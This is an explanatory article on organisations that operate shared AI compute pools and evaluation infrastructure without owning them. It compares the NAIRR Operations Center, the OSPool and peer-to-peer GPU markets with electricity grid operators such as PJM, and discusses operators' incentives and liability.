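# Neutral operators that run shared AI compute and evaluation infrastructure without owning it

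## What it means to operate infrastructure without owning it

A non-owning operator controls the day-to-day use of infrastructure that belongs to others. The best-known examples run electricity grids. Across much of North America, non-profit organisations decide minute by minute which power stations run and which lines carry their output, while utilities own the stations and lines. AI now has such operators too. In September 2026 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a centre to run the National AI Research Resource, a shared supply of computing, data and models that public bodies and companies provide to researchers. Outside testing of AI models is often similar, since the testers seldom own the model and may not own the machines they test it on.

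There is little direct research on non-owning operators in AI. The longest record comes from electricity, where such bodies have run large grids since the late 1990s. Lessons from electricity apply to AI only by analogy, and the analogy is stronger in some respects than in others.

### Five roles in one cluster

Suppose a university has 500 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computation) in a basement. The question of who is in charge of them has at least five answers.

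The university owns the cluster. It can sell the machines when they age, and it decides anything the contracts don't cover, a power economists call residual control rights. A science ministry funds the cluster. It paid for the chips and pays the electricity bill, but it owns none of the equipment. A non-profit company operates the cluster. Its engineers install software, hand out accounts, start and stop jobs, and take overheating machines out of service. A panel of scientists from other institutions allocates computing time, deciding which users get how much and when. An independent board oversees the arrangement. It checks that the company follows the panel's decisions, and it can dismiss the company.

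Suppose a graduate student asks for 20,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour). The panel grants 12,000. The company's scheduling software queues the job and starts it on Tuesday night on 100 chips, where it will take five days. On the third day a power supply fails, so the company moves the job, and the university has to decide whether to repair the machine or scrap it. The student later complains that a job from one of the university's own laboratories jumped the queue, and the board investigates.

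Operating and allocating are the hardest of these roles to keep apart. A panel that meets twice a year cannot decide when each job starts, so whoever runs the queue makes hundreds of small allocation decisions, regardless of the charter. An operator that wanted to favour someone could probably do so most easily through these decisions.

Owning and operating can also be separate in practice when one body nominally does both. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) distinguishes legal sovereignty (formal control over ownership, jurisdiction and access rights) from operational sovereignty (the ability to observe, decide and act on the infrastructure in practice). A government that owns a data centre has little operational sovereignty over it if it relies on a foreign supplier to monitor the facility and carry out the government's commands.

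In practice, one organisation usually holds more than one of these roles. In the US research resource, for example, NSF both funds and oversees the operations centre. Under NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), the centre gets no money to buy or run the main hardware, or to hold the competitions that select that hardware.

### Neutrality and non-ownership

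An operator is neutral when it has no stake in which user, supplier or tested company does well. Ownership is only one possible source of such a stake. The non-profit company in the basement example owns no chips, but it would no longer be neutral if half its directors came from a start-up waiting for GPU time. If the university dismissed the company and ran the cluster itself, purely for outsiders, it would be neutral despite owning every machine, as long as none of its own laboratories wanted time and it earned nothing from any user's success.

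US electricity law treats a grid operator's independence from market participants as a separate matter from whether it owns the lines. Under the federal rule in eCFR's *Regional Transmission Organizations*, the operator, its employees and its non-stakeholder directors may hold no financial interest in any market participant, and no participant or class of participants may control its decisions. Market participants include companies that sell or broker power and anyone else whose commercial interests the operator's decisions would significantly affect. The operator may still own the lines, because a utility can comply with the rule by transferring ownership along with control. In FERC's *Regional Transmission Organizations* (2000), the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission accepted that both companies that own wires and bodies that don't could qualify as operators.

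An operator can own no infrastructure and still have ties to an interested party. Pollitt (2011), in *Lessons from the History of Independent System Operators in the Energy Sector*, gives the example of Gaslink, which ran Ireland's gas network without owning the pipes but was a subsidiary of the company that did. He noted that "independent" gas operators often still belonged to the former incumbent or to a state holding company. *Replacing the Utility Transmission Syndicates Control* (2025) argues more broadly that the commercial interests with formal power and informal influence over regional decisions in US electricity are largely the same as twenty-five years ago, and that the resulting governance holds the industry back for their benefit. This is an argument about who holds power, and a measurement of biased decisions would be stronger evidence. It still means that owning no wires is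 not enough to show that an operator is neutral.

An operator that treats all users equally may still favour one supplier. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads the new US operations centre with a partner in Texas. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) describes both as providers of advanced computing themselves, so they could have an interest in whose machines researchers use.

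### What an independent system operator does

An independent system operator (ISO) runs an electricity grid without owning the wires. US regulators also use the name "regional transmission organization". *Regional Transmission Organizations, Independent System Operators, and Traditional Wholesale Electricity Markets*, a guide from the national laboratory PNNL, treats the two as functionally similar and reports that their territories include about two-thirds of US electricity consumers. PJM, one of the largest, covers all or part of thirteen states. Its members own the power stations and lines and also trade in the markets it runs (PJM, 2020).

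An ISO's main job is to keep supply equal to demand at every moment, as cheaply as the lines allow. Suppose a town needs 100 megawatts. A distant power station charges $20 a megawatt-hour, a station in the town charges $50, and the line from the distant station can safely carry 60 megawatts. The ISO takes 60 megawatts from the distant station and 40 from the local one. In markets like PJM's, where prices differ by location, power then costs $20 at the far end of the line and $50 in the town, and the gap suggests that a bigger line might be worth building. PJM recalculates its prices every five minutes at every connection point on its grid.

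To do this, the ISO needs authority over other people's property. Under the federal rule, it alone approves or refuses requests to use the lines. It can order a generator to change its output when reliability requires it, and an owner needs the ISO's consent to the date of a line shutdown for scheduled maintenance. It also calculates for itself how much each line can carry, watches the market for abuse, and plans expansions. The owners keep title to their lines and the right to recover the cost of the lines through the charges.

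An ISO can do all this while owning very little property, which economists call being asset-light. According to Pollitt, PJM had about 725 employees around 2010 and a yearly budget of about $252 million, including debt service. It directed more than 56,000 miles of line that served 51 million people.

### Pollitt's five models

*The arguments for and against ownership unbundling of energy transmission networks* (Pollitt, 2007) sorts the ways grids divide ownership and control into five models. The examples below are Pollitt's, but the AI counterparts are analogies added here.

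| Model | Who owns and who operates the grid | Example | Nearest AI counterpart (analogy only) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent transmission system operator (ITSO) | One company does both and has no stake in generation or retail | National Grid, UK (at the time) | A public computing centre that owns its machines and builds no AI products |
| Legally unbundled operator | A separate legal company does both, but a power generator owns that company | RTE, France | An AI developer's cloud subsidiary, which also rents machines to the developer's rivals |
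| Independent system operator (ISO) | The ISO operates; utilities that also generate or sell power may own the lines | PJM, US | A centre that coordinates machines belonging to universities and AI companies |
| Hybrid | The ISO operates; a separate company owns the lines and has no stake in generation or retail | Chile, Argentina | A neutral operator running machines that belong to a data-centre landlord |
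| Vertically integrated utility | One company does both, and generates and sells power too | Traditional European utilities | An AI developer that lets outsiders onto its own cluster on its own terms |

Pollitt favoured two of the five, the ITSO and the hybrid, where the owner of the lines has no stake in generation either. He concluded that the ISO and the legally unbundled company both "have problems or lack an economic rationale". He acknowledged that the statistical evidence was weak and that his argument rested on the case studies.

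Grids have a physical reason for central control that computing lacks. Power flowing between two points spreads over every available path, so one utility's sales load a neighbour's lines whether the neighbour agrees or not, and somebody has to manage the whole network. An AI job stays on the machines it is sent to. A user who dislikes one cluster can also rent another if they can afford it, whereas a power station can rarely choose a different grid. The case for a single operator of AI computing therefore has to rest on fairness and convenience, which makes it weaker than the case for a single grid operator.

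### Why anyone separates the roles

The main reason to separate operation from ownership is that an owner that competes with its users can favour itself. Suppose the company that runs the line also owned the town's power station, and its engineers declared the line safe for 50 megawatts instead of 60. The station would sell 50 megawatts instead of 40, and an outsider would struggle to prove that the engineers had any motive other than caution. FERC based its order of 2000 on this concern. It had earlier told utilities to separate the staff who ran their lines from the staff who sold their power, but concluded that this might not be enough to stop discrimination. Similarly, an AI developer that rents GPUs to a rival could put its own jobs ahead of the rival's in a busy month.

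A perceived conflict of interest matters even if nobody catches the owner cheating, because a company that expects unfair treatment will not build a power station, or a research programme, that depends on the operator's goodwill. Britain's electricity and gas system operators were for years legally separate companies inside National Grid plc. Addleshaw Goddard (2024), a law firm, lists a "perceived conflict of interest" with the group's commercial business among the reasons for taking them out. On 1 October 2024 a public body, the National Energy System Operator (NESO), took over, so Pollitt's standard example of an ITSO no longer fits the category. NESO's *National Energy System Operator launches today* (2024) describes the new body as operationally independent of government and industry.

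Separation also lets several owners share one operator without selling anything, which Pollitt thought was a key benefit of the ISO. Merging several companies' grids into one requires asset sales, which are politically difficult, especially when a government is a shareholder. He believed this difficulty led to the creation of Bosnia's ISO and was a factor in Ireland's. He also judged that US state regulators might more readily let a utility hand over the operation of its lines than the lines themselves. PJM grew in this way. Three utilities began pooling their power in 1927 to save money, and the pool became an independent organisation seventy years later. This reason for separation seems to apply to AI better than most of the grid analogy does, since universities and cloud companies are unlikely to sell their machines to a common owner but may well lend time on them.

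AI raises an additional worry about who sets the agenda. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the organisations that control computing power also control what gets built and evaluated. If so, taking control away from the owner matters even if the owner treats every paying customer alike. But this only shifts the power to set the agenda to whoever allocates the computing power, so it also matters who that is.

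Separation has drawbacks. Pollitt cites a review of twelve studies of electricity companies, eleven of which found benefits from keeping the stages of the business together. People inside one firm share information and settle problems that separate organizations have to address in contracts.

### What a compute pool and evaluation infrastructure consist of

A compute pool is computing capacity from one or more owners that many users can draw on under common rules. Running one takes GPUs, storage, and fast networks between them, as well as a website where users apply, a system of accounts, allocation rules, software that queues jobs and meters their use, and staff who help when a job crashes. Organisations called resource providers run the machines and often own them, while the pool's operator manages the shared system through which users get access. Power grids mostly don't split the operator's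 role this way, so a pool operator can have much less direct control than an ISO, which gives generators orders in real time.

Institutions need to agree on terms before they can pool their idle machines. *DICOMPUTE* (2026), a framework for distributed AI computing, points out that even in the same country, a hospital cannot count on a university's spare capacity until the two settle who owns what, who maintains it, which model licences apply, who responds to an incident, and how to enforce the allocation policy.

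They also need some assurance that the machines do what the operator tells them. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, take this problem to its extreme with a proposed market that sends AI jobs to graphics cards in strangers' homes and offices. The owner of a card could run a smaller, cheaper model than the customer requested, and checking an answer costs about as much as computing it again. Their remedy is to hold back each owner's pay for some days, re-run a few randomly chosen jobs after delivery, and confiscate the held pay of anyone caught. Cheating on a job does not pay as long as

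p × d × (B + E) ≥ g

where p is the chance of a check, d the chance that a check exposes a cheat, B any deposit, E the pay held back, and g the gain from cheating once. A busier machine has more pay at risk, so each of its jobs needs less checking. With a seven-day delay, 90% detection and a safety factor of two, about 0.32 re-runs per machine per day would suffice at any volume of work. False alarms are the weak point. If honest owners will tolerate losing at most 1% of their income to mistaken penalties, the scheme fails once checks wrongly flag more than 0.9% of the honest jobs they examine. These results come from a simplified model, and one of the two authors works for a company, so they show how such a pool could work and not yet that one does.

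Evaluation infrastructure consists of the tests used to assess an AI model, isolated environments where the model can act without affecting real systems, computing power, and access to the model. Access can range from sending the model questions over the internet to inspecting its internal parameters. An outside evaluator may own only the tests it wrote. It may run them on rented machines or on the developer's, and the developer can withdraw the model.

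The grid analogy is weakest here. A utility that hands operation of its lines to an ISO wants them to carry power and earn revenue, and nobody is grading the utility. A developer that gives an evaluator access to its model is having its own product tested, and it may lose sales or face restrictions if the result is bad. The evaluator therefore depends on the party with the strongest interest in the outcome, which puts it in a harder position than an ISO.

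In both settings the operator owns little, so it has little to lose if it does the job badly and needs some other reason to do it well. Somebody else has to buy the next machines, knowing that another body will decide who uses them and that the terms could worsen once the money is spent. Economists call this danger hold-up, and it raises the question of who will pay for new capacity.

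## How a shared AI compute pool is run by a body that does not own it

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024. NSF led it with 14 other federal agencies, and 28 companies and non-profits contributed computing time, models, data and software. Several separately funded teams divided the pilot's daily work, and NSF created the Operations Center to bring that work together. Following one request from start to finish shows roughly how much an operator that owns no machines can control.

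### One request, from catalogue to final report

A biologist at a small college who wants to train a model to recognise crop diseases would start with the NAIRR pilot's catalogue. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists what it held in January 2026. Five university computer systems had a total of 1,360 Nvidia H100 and Grace Hopper chips, and other machines had older or more unusual chips. Microsoft, IBM and Voltage Park offered cloud computing, and companies including Anthropic and OpenAI offered access to their models.

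The companies offer services instead of money. UIDP, a body that links universities and companies, valued these in-kind contributions at $80 million a year when the pilot had made just over 340 awards, alongside $30 million that NSF had invested. In-kind figures are often based on list prices, so the cost to the companies may have been lower.

The biologist then writes a proposal of up to three pages, which she can submit at any time. Her project must involve AI, everyone who uses the resources must work in the United States, and she must share the results openly. She has twelve months to use any resources she receives.

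Much of an applicant's proposal is a calculation of how much compute the project needs. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) gives good and weak examples. In a good one, an earlier training run took about 500 GPU-hours and the team plans 200 runs, split between two machines, so the half on Purdue University's GPUs needs 50,000 GPU-hours. In a weak one, the team requests 18,000 hours on machines with four GPUs each, which is 72,000 GPU-hours, and supports this with past experiments that took about 1,000 or 2,000.

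A third example is a request for OpenAI tokens (the units of text that a language model reads and writes) instead of a machine. The tokens are for a public data service that would use 50 million input tokens a month at $5 per million and 75 million output tokens at $15 per million. The monthly cost is given as $1,335, although those prices give $1,375. The pool therefore handles GPU-hours, tokens and dollars of credit together. An hour on a university's GPU can't be swapped for a batch of OpenAI tokens the way a grid operator can swap a megawatt from one power station for a megawatt from another.

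Reviews take place in monthly rounds, and at least two reviewers read each proposal. Among other things, they judge whether the method is feasible, whether the team is ready to start and whether it needs the pilot's resources. A matching committee then assigns the successful projects to particular resources. The committee can reduce a project's allocation or move the project to different hardware.

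Every resource provider has a representative on that committee. Grid regulators would be wary of this, since US rules forbid market participants from controlling a grid operator's decisions. But a company that donates computing time might stop if it had no say in who used that time. Applicants who want only government-funded machines can ask to keep their proposals hidden from the private partners, presumably because some researchers don't want companies to see their unpublished ideas.

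The biologist hears back within three months, and setting up her access takes another one to three weeks. From then on she deals mostly with the provider. If she gets time on a University of Illinois machine, her job starts when it reaches the front of that machine's queue. The provider's staff are also her first source of help. A shared support team handles what they don't cover, and she can file a ticket or attend monthly office hours. She must submit brief progress reports and a final report to the pilot, and its website lists her name, project and allocation.

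Two other routes give different people more influence. A start-up request gets an answer within two weeks but covers only one resource, for up to three months. "Deep Partnerships" let companies work closely with selected research projects, and the subjects, deadlines and review times vary by company. A Deep Partnership probably gives a company much more influence over which research happens than a seat on the matching committee does.

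Federal officials set the rules for the NAIRR Pilot. According to the pilot's description of its governance, the agencies that contribute resources make up a steering committee, and a federal programme office recruits partners and writes the allocation policies. Three working groups manage allocations, run the website and support users day to day. In terms of the five roles set out earlier, reviewers and the matching committee make the allocation decisions under federal policy, and the allocations group administers them.

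### The terms of the Operations Center

In September 2025 NSF invited bids to run the permanent successor to these arrangements, offering up to $35 million over up to five years. The centre cannot spend this money on the main hardware, the competitions that select that hardware, or its own research, though it may run supporting hardware such as a web server. NSF also barred bidders from offering their own money.

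The restriction on competitions applies only to choosing which machines enter the pool. The centre may later take over the separate job of deciding which researchers get time on them.

For comparison, NSF gave the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center (PSC) just under $4 million to keep one machine, Bridges-2, running for two more years, until September 2027. The money covers core functions and data-centre costs such as power and space. So the Operations Center costs about as much per year as keeping three or four such machines running, not counting new chips. Its yearly budget is also less than a tenth of what UIDP said companies were contributing in kind.

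NSF requires the winner to submit a detailed plan after three months and an updated plan for measuring results after six. Within twelve months, the winner must replace the pilot's website with its own and submit a plan for handling allocations and user support. At 24 months, NSF reviews the winner's performance and the two agree on further milestones. If the winner performs well, it can get another five years, provided NSF still has the money and the same priorities.

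On 1 September 2026 NSF announced that the San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC) had won, with the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC) as its partner. Bruch reports an award of $35 million, the full amount on offer. The two centres' own machines contain 744 of the 1,360 newer Nvidia chips mentioned above.

A group led from San Diego built the original pilot portal, according to SDSC (2024), and one of the new centre's leaders at TACC worked on the portal and in the pilot's coordination office. The new portal will use software that TACC developed for earlier projects. This continuity should make the handover easier, but it also means that NSF has chosen people who helped to build the system to reorganise it.

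When NSF made the award, the separately funded pilot teams still handled allocation, user support and the collection of usage figures. The centre may propose to take over these functions, to keep working with the existing teams, or to do some of each. Any change must take at least six months after NSF's management office approves it. If the centre's year to write the plan began with the announcement, and it uses the full year, a new allocation system is unlikely to be complete before March 2028. The deadline for finishing all the transfers would be September 2028.

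By then the centre will have inherited a fairly large programme. Apon (2026), in *Resources and Funding Opportunites for Research and Education*, counted more than 620 projects and 61 classrooms in January 2026. In September NSF put the number of research projects at over 800, and Bruch reports about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states. These figures are good evidence of demand but much weaker evidence of scientific value, because they don't show what the same researchers would have managed without the pilot.

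The programme's legal status is also uncertain. Apon described the pilot as complete and said NSF was moving on to the full resource, but Congress had not given NAIRR permanent status when NSF announced the centre. Senators from both parties had reintroduced a bill to do so earlier in the year, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet.

### What the centre can and cannot control

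The centre probably has the most influence through the portal. NSF wants this to be the single place where researchers find out what the pool offers, get advice on which resources suit their project, and apply for them. Most applicants will not know whether their work is better suited to an H100 at Illinois or an unusual accelerator in San Diego, so they will tend to take the advice. The centre can therefore steer demand towards particular providers without making any formal allocation decisions.

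The operator also has some power over standards. It sets security requirements for users, partners and resources, and works out with NSF's office what a dataset needs before it can join the pool. It decides how to train and support newcomers. It also develops the measures of success, which NSF's office refines. These measures could affect which projects look worthwhile. Possible measures include the number of students and researchers served, the number of start-ups founded, and the share of papers at leading AI conferences that acknowledge NAIRR.

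There are checks on these powers. The centre must set up a forum of users that elects its own chair and board. NSF can also pay a different organisation to evaluate the whole programme.

NSF makes the larger decisions. It chooses which proposed machines to fund and for how long, and its management office approves the centre's plans. If NSF had refused to extend Bridges-2, a machine with 80 H100s and 264 older GPUs could have left the pool, and the centre could only have helped the machine's users move elsewhere.

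Providers keep control of their own machines and can add their own eligibility rules. Companies decide how much to give and when to stop. Slides from September 2025 and January 2026 list three big contributors, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Nvidia's DGX Cloud, as "on pause". They may have been paused because their pledges were used up, rather than because the companies had lost interest. ALCF's *NAIRR Program*, a copy of the pilot's call for proposals on a national laboratory's website, warned that resources might leave the catalogue once projects had used what a provider had pledged.

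The Operations Center controls access to the pool, but the providers control what happens once access is granted. Unlike a grid operator, the Center cannot direct what any machine does, and so far it only partly qualifies as a non-owning operator.

### Other ways to pool machines

Other pools divide the work differently. The table shows who chooses the users, who runs the jobs, who pays when machines are idle, and who can withdraw.

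| Design | Who chooses users | Who runs the job | Who bears idle capacity | Who can withdraw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NAIRR, federally funded machines | Reviewers and a matching committee | The computing centre | Mostly the public, which pays for the machine | NSF, by ending its support |
| NAIRR, company contributions | Reviewers and a matching committee | The company | The company | The company, subject to what it has pledged |
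| OSPool | The operator, under a fair-share rule | Campus machines, through the operator's software | The campus | The campus, at almost any moment |
| Public purchase of private GPU time | The government or a body it appoints | The private supplier | Depends on the contract | Either side, as the contract allows |
| Peer-to-peer network | A gateway that matches jobs to machines | The machine's owner | The owner | The owner, at almost any moment |

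#### The OSPool

The Open Science Pool (OSPool) collects spare computing capacity from American campuses and laboratories. OSG, the consortium that runs it, doesn't own the contributed machines. In *Campus Services and the Contributor Community*, Cartwright, Koch and Rynge (2026) promise contributors that they will "remain in control" of their resources, and the pool's design makes this promise believable.

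To use the pool, a researcher needs only an account and an affiliation with an eligible US institution. She doesn't have to write a three-page proposal or have a committee match her to a machine. If she submits 2,000 small jobs, OSG's software responds to the queue by sending the campuses requests for capacity, in the form of placeholder jobs. Each campus's scheduler, the program that controls what runs on its machines, may or may not run a placeholder (Cartwright 2026). If it does, the machine temporarily joins the pool and starts running the researcher's jobs.

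The campus that owns a machine therefore decides on each use before it starts, and can take the machine back partway through. ACCESS's *OSG Open Science Pool* lists "preemption" among the pool's features, meaning that a more important job can displace one that is already running. A pool like this suits thousands of short, independent jobs, because losing one wastes little work. It is poorly suited to training a large model on hundreds of chips for weeks, because each chip has to wait for the others.

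Capacity also changes with the owners' needs. ACCESS's *Open Science Grid* says that the pool's size depends on how many jobs are waiting and on what the contributing sites have available, often as "backfill" that uses gaps in a local cluster's schedule. A contributing campus would bear the cost of idle machines even without the pool, since it bought them for its own researchers. Lending out the gaps takes some additional electricity and staff time.

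OSG's campus coordinator says that campuses contribute to the OSPool because they want to become "part of something bigger" (Goeking, 2024). Grant conditions probably matter as well. Apon notes that campuses with grants from one NSF computing programme share 20% of the computing and storage, most often through the OSPool and its data network.

OSG has much more power over users than over owners. Its rules let staff stop jobs, delete data and close accounts, sometimes without notice, to keep the system working for everyone else. It also uses software to continuously divide capacity among those who want it, under a fair-share policy.

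The pool has grown quickly on these terms. CHTC's *OSPool Boasts 48% Growth in Users* reports 102 contributing institutions and 730 users over the latest twelve months. Completed jobs more than doubled, from 185 million in 2024 to 421 million in 2026, although the article gives the increase as 56%. The job count is only a rough measure of growth, because one job can take a minute or a day.

#### ACCESS and the National Research Platform

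ACCESS, one of two other American programmes that overlap with NAIRR, allocates time on machines that NSF has funded. According to Apon, about 20,000 researchers and students use it. Applicants for a small first allocation need to write only a paragraph of explanation. A team separate from the computing centres writes and runs the allocation rules, with advice from the providers and others, and ACCESS says that NSF approves the rules.

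Some machines appear in both the ACCESS and NAIRR catalogues, so the Operations Center may control only one of the queues for such a machine even if it takes over NAIRR's allocations. According to ACCESS's support pages, using the OSPool does not, by default, consume a researcher's ACCESS allocation.

The National Research Platform comes closer to the electricity model than NAIRR does. Led by UC San Diego and two partners, it links more than 1,400 GPUs at 84 organisations. According to Apon, it offers to operate an institution's AI equipment in that institution's data centre. A college can buy a few GPUs without hiring specialists to look after them, and outsiders can use them through a common system. The platform thus operates, in the ordinary sense of the word, machines it doesn't own, which the NAIRR centre doesn't yet do. Because the machines stay in the college's own building, the college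 presumably has a strong position in any disagreement with the platform.

#### Buying time from private suppliers

India subsidises the purchase of GPU time from private suppliers. A government that does this doesn't depend on donations or on unused time on a university's machines, but it has to pay for the GPU time, and the contract determines who loses money when demand is low.

Suppose a supplier sets aside 1,000 GPUs at $2 an hour each and researchers use 60% of the available hours. If the government pays only for hours used, the supplier earns nothing on the other 40%. It will probably ask for a higher price next time, or rent the idle chips to someone else and have fewer available when researchers want them. If the government reserves all 1,000, it also pays for the idle hours, so each hour used costs it about $3.33. This gives the supplier a steady income and the government a reason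 to find more users.

Unlike a donor, a supplier under contract cannot pause without paying whatever penalty it agreed to. When the contract ends, however, the government owns no machines, and if GPUs have become scarce it may have to pay much more to renew. Reliable access over many years requires long contracts, which put more of the risk of idle or outdated chips on the public.

#### Peer-to-peer networks

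Peer-to-peer networks separate ownership from operation most fully, because the computers can belong to thousands of strangers. Volunteer projects such as SETI@home have worked this way for decades. Paid networks for AI are newer, and most detailed designs are still proposals.

In the market that Lin and Zhang propose, the owner of a graphics card signs an offer stating which models the card can run, when, and at what price. A gateway tests the card and sends it suitable jobs. Both sides sign a receipt for each finished job, and then the random checks and delayed payment described earlier apply. One organisation can be gateway, auditor and paymaster at first, but Lin and Zhang propose that it hand over its powers one at a time, so that others keep the records, judge disputes and eventually release the money.

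Under this design, the owner bears the cost of idle capacity, but the gateway strongly influences how much capacity sits idle. Lin and Zhang give an example using the published prices of BeeNet, a small network already in operation. An owner earns 5.6 cents for every million tokens its card produces. If the card handles one request at a time, the electricity for those tokens costs 7.8 cents, so the owner loses money. If the gateway sends enough requests for the card to process many together, at four times the speed, the electricity costs 1.9 cents and the owner makes a profit. The calculation assumes electricity at eight cents a kilowatt-hour, and many households pay more.

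Owners can also switch off their machines whenever they like, so under the proposal, copies of each model would be kept in several places. If three home machines are each available 90% of the time and fail independently, all three will be down only 0.1% of the time. But failures often happen together, for example when a storm cuts power to a whole town. The gateway would therefore keep a small amount of stable capacity as a backup, so even this operator would probably need to own or rent some machines.

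Such a network is likely to be cheap only at modest volumes. *DICOMPUTE*, another proposal without measured results, compares a central data centre with a distributed pool. The data centre has higher fixed costs and the pool has a higher cost per request. They cost the same at a monthly volume of

Q = (F₁ − F₂) / (v₂ − v₁)

where F₁ and v₁ are the data centre's fixed monthly cost and cost per request, and F₂ and v₂ are the pool's. With invented figures of $6,000 and $0.0004 for the data centre, and $1,500 and $0.0012 for the pool, the two break even at 5.625 million requests a month. At one million requests the pool costs $2,700 against $6,400. At ten million it costs $13,500 against $10,000. A low fixed cost can also be misleading if the owners are paying for the hardware themselves, and the proposal rightly counts depreciation and downtime as real costs of the pool.

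BeeNet is the closest of these to a working example, but the evidence about it is thin. Lin and Zhang sent it 32 requests, and all of them succeeded, but every response came with the same hardware label, so the test provides almost no evidence of how a large group of independent owners would behave. BeeNet has completed only the first stage of the proposed handover, in which outsiders supply the machines. Its operator still keeps the accounts, audits the work and pays the owners, who have to trust it to do all three honestly.

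## What motivates an operator with little of its own at stake

An operator that carelessly ruins machines it doesn't own loses only what it can be made to pay through a court, a regulator or a contract, whereas an owner would have to buy new ones. Pollitt saw this as a particular problem for ISOs, because they own few assets and the penalties they can pay may be tiny compared with the damage from a regional blackout.

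### Why small penalties may mean too little care

Economists call a party "judgment-proof" if it could cause more harm than it can pay for. The economist Steven Shavell analysed their behaviour in *The judgment proof problem* (1986). An example with invented numbers shows how his argument applies to an operator.

Suppose a pool's storage system has a 10% chance each year of a fault that would destroy data worth 100 to its users. The operator can spend 2 on a precaution that cuts the chance to 2%. This would lower the users' expected loss from 10 to 2, a saving of 8. But the operator has only 10, so it can't lose more than that. Its own expected loss would fall from 1 to 0.2. That saves it 0.8, which is less than the 2 it would have to spend, so it doesn't take the precaution.

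In general, the operator takes the precaution only if

(p₀ − p₁) × A ≥ c

where p₀ and p₁ are the chances of the accident without and with the precaution, A is the most the operator can lose, and c is the cost of the precaution. Here 0.08 × A must be at least 2, so A must be at least 25. The operator doesn't need to be rich enough to pay for the whole loss. If the precaution cost 6 it would still be worth taking, but A would have to be at least 75.

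The threshold also depends on the penalty rule. If the operator pays only when it has skipped the precaution, taking the precaution removes all risk of a penalty, so A need only be 20. Dari Mattiacci (2003) emphasised that the type of precaution matters too. If the operator could instead spend 2 on backups that leave the chance of a fault at 10% but reduce the damage from 100 to 20, total expected damage would again fall by 8. An operator with 10 would gain nothing from the backups, because a fault would take all 10 either way. A would have to reach 40 before the backups paid for themselves.

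However, Friehe (2007), in *A note on judgment proofness and risk aversion*, showed that some people with few assets may spend more on care than richer people if they are risk-averse enough. A small non-profit that would have to close after one large penalty might behave this way.

An operator of shared AI infrastructure could cause damage far greater than its own stake. UIDP valued the companies' contributions at more than ten times the NAIRR Operations Center's yearly budget, so an error that wasted a tenth of those contributions would cost more than the centre spends in a year. The centre's two hosts belong to large public universities with far more money, but the terms of the award determine how much of that money is at risk. Dari Mattiacci pointed out that a legal cap on liability has the same effect as a lack of assets.

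### Fines that customers pay

In its *Order Providing Guidance on Recovery of Reliability Penalty Costs* (2008), the US energy regulator FERC acknowledged that non-profit grid operators might not have the reserves to pay fines for breaking reliability rules. But it worried that operators would have less reason to follow the rules if they could pass every fine on to their customers. It therefore rejected both a blanket exemption and automatic recovery of fines from customers. Operators would have to request recovery each time, and FERC would consider the soundness of their compliance programme, any gross negligence, and any involvement by managers.

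In 2023, after agreeing to pay $140,000 for two violations, the grid operator PJM asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to let it recover the money from its customers. Until 2022, PJM had charged rates that could leave it with a surplus, from which it could have paid a fine, but its new rates passed its costs through to customers and left no surplus. FERC's *Order on Recovery of Penalty Assessments* (2023) let PJM recover the whole amount, so PJM bore none of the fine itself. The estimated cost to customers was less than a fifth of a cent per megawatt-hour.

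Public Citizen, a consumer group, wanted PJM's executives and board to pay instead. It said that ISO New England had reduced executive pay to fund a penalty in 2022. PJM replied that ISO New England had chosen to absorb the cost, in a case that involved allegations against managers. FERC sided with PJM and said it did not need to know whether PJM's executives received bonuses for reliability. The case shows how a funding formula can leave an operator with nothing of its own to lose, though it doesn't show that PJM was careless. PJM had reported both violations itself, and the enforcement body found neither intentional nor grossly negligent.

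Larger fines would raise the question of who is to blame, because an operator relies on other companies for some tasks and their mistakes can put it in breach of a rule. In 2007 the Midwest's grid operator asked for permission to pass fines on to the customers it held responsible. FERC rejected the request and later agreed with the enforcement body that operators should not run duplicate investigations. A compute pool would have similar disputes. If a researcher loses a week's work on a university's machine, the cause might be the operator's software, the university's cooling system or the researcher's own code.

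### Why National Grid could carry more risk

Britain could use stronger incentives while National Grid both owned the high-voltage lines in England and Wales and ran the system. After privatisation, National Grid had strong incentives to reduce congestion, and Pollitt judged that it did so very successfully, by using the existing network better and investing modestly. The incentive payments ranged from a £15 million loss to a £48 million gain.

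System operation brought in only about £83 million a year, so the worst result amounted to 18% of that revenue and the best to 58%. But National Grid also earned about £1.1 billion a year from its lines, so the payments were only 1 to 4% of its combined revenue, an amount a large company can absorb.

A separate operator would find this much harder. It spends most of its money on staff, software and overheads, and can't easily cut these by a fifth after a bad year. It would need reserves, which someone would have to provide, or loans, but it owns no lines to offer as security. Pollitt concluded that giving a separate operator such a powerful incentive would be costly.

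Rewards can replace penalties, but they are expensive. In the storage example, the operator could lose 10 after an accident and receive a bonus of 15 in any year without one. The difference is 25, just enough to make the precaution worthwhile for the operator. But 98% of years would have no accident, so the bonus would cost an average of 14.7 a year for a precaution worth 8. The funder could offset this by reducing the operator's basic fee, but then the operator might be unable to pay its staff after an accident.

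### Two attempts at for-profit operation

In 1998 Alberta held a competition for a five-year commercial contract to operate its grid, which a subsidiary of Ireland's state-owned utility won. According to Pollitt, who relied partly on press reports, the province ended the arrangement because the contract was too inflexible. The arrangement was also expensive, and the operator's separation from the power pool, where companies traded electricity, caused difficulties. Pollitt presumed that bidders had needed the prospect of large profits, which are hard to defend politically once a company earns them.

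Alberta then merged the contractor's role with the power pool to create a non-profit operator. The *Transmission Must Run Investigation Report* (2005), by the Market Surveillance Administrator, the province's electricity watchdog, listed this reorganisation among the past events that still affected confidence in the market.

The Alliance organisation in the American Midwest never began operating. It started in 1999 with ten utilities, eight of which wanted to appoint Britain's National Grid to run their combined system for profit. FERC thought the costs would probably be too high and encouraged the utilities to join existing operators. The utilities had planned to recover the operator's charges from their customers through regulated prices, so they had little reason to bargain hard. A for-profit operator would also have needed a regulator to limit its profits, and Pollitt thought American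 regulators lacked experience in doing this.

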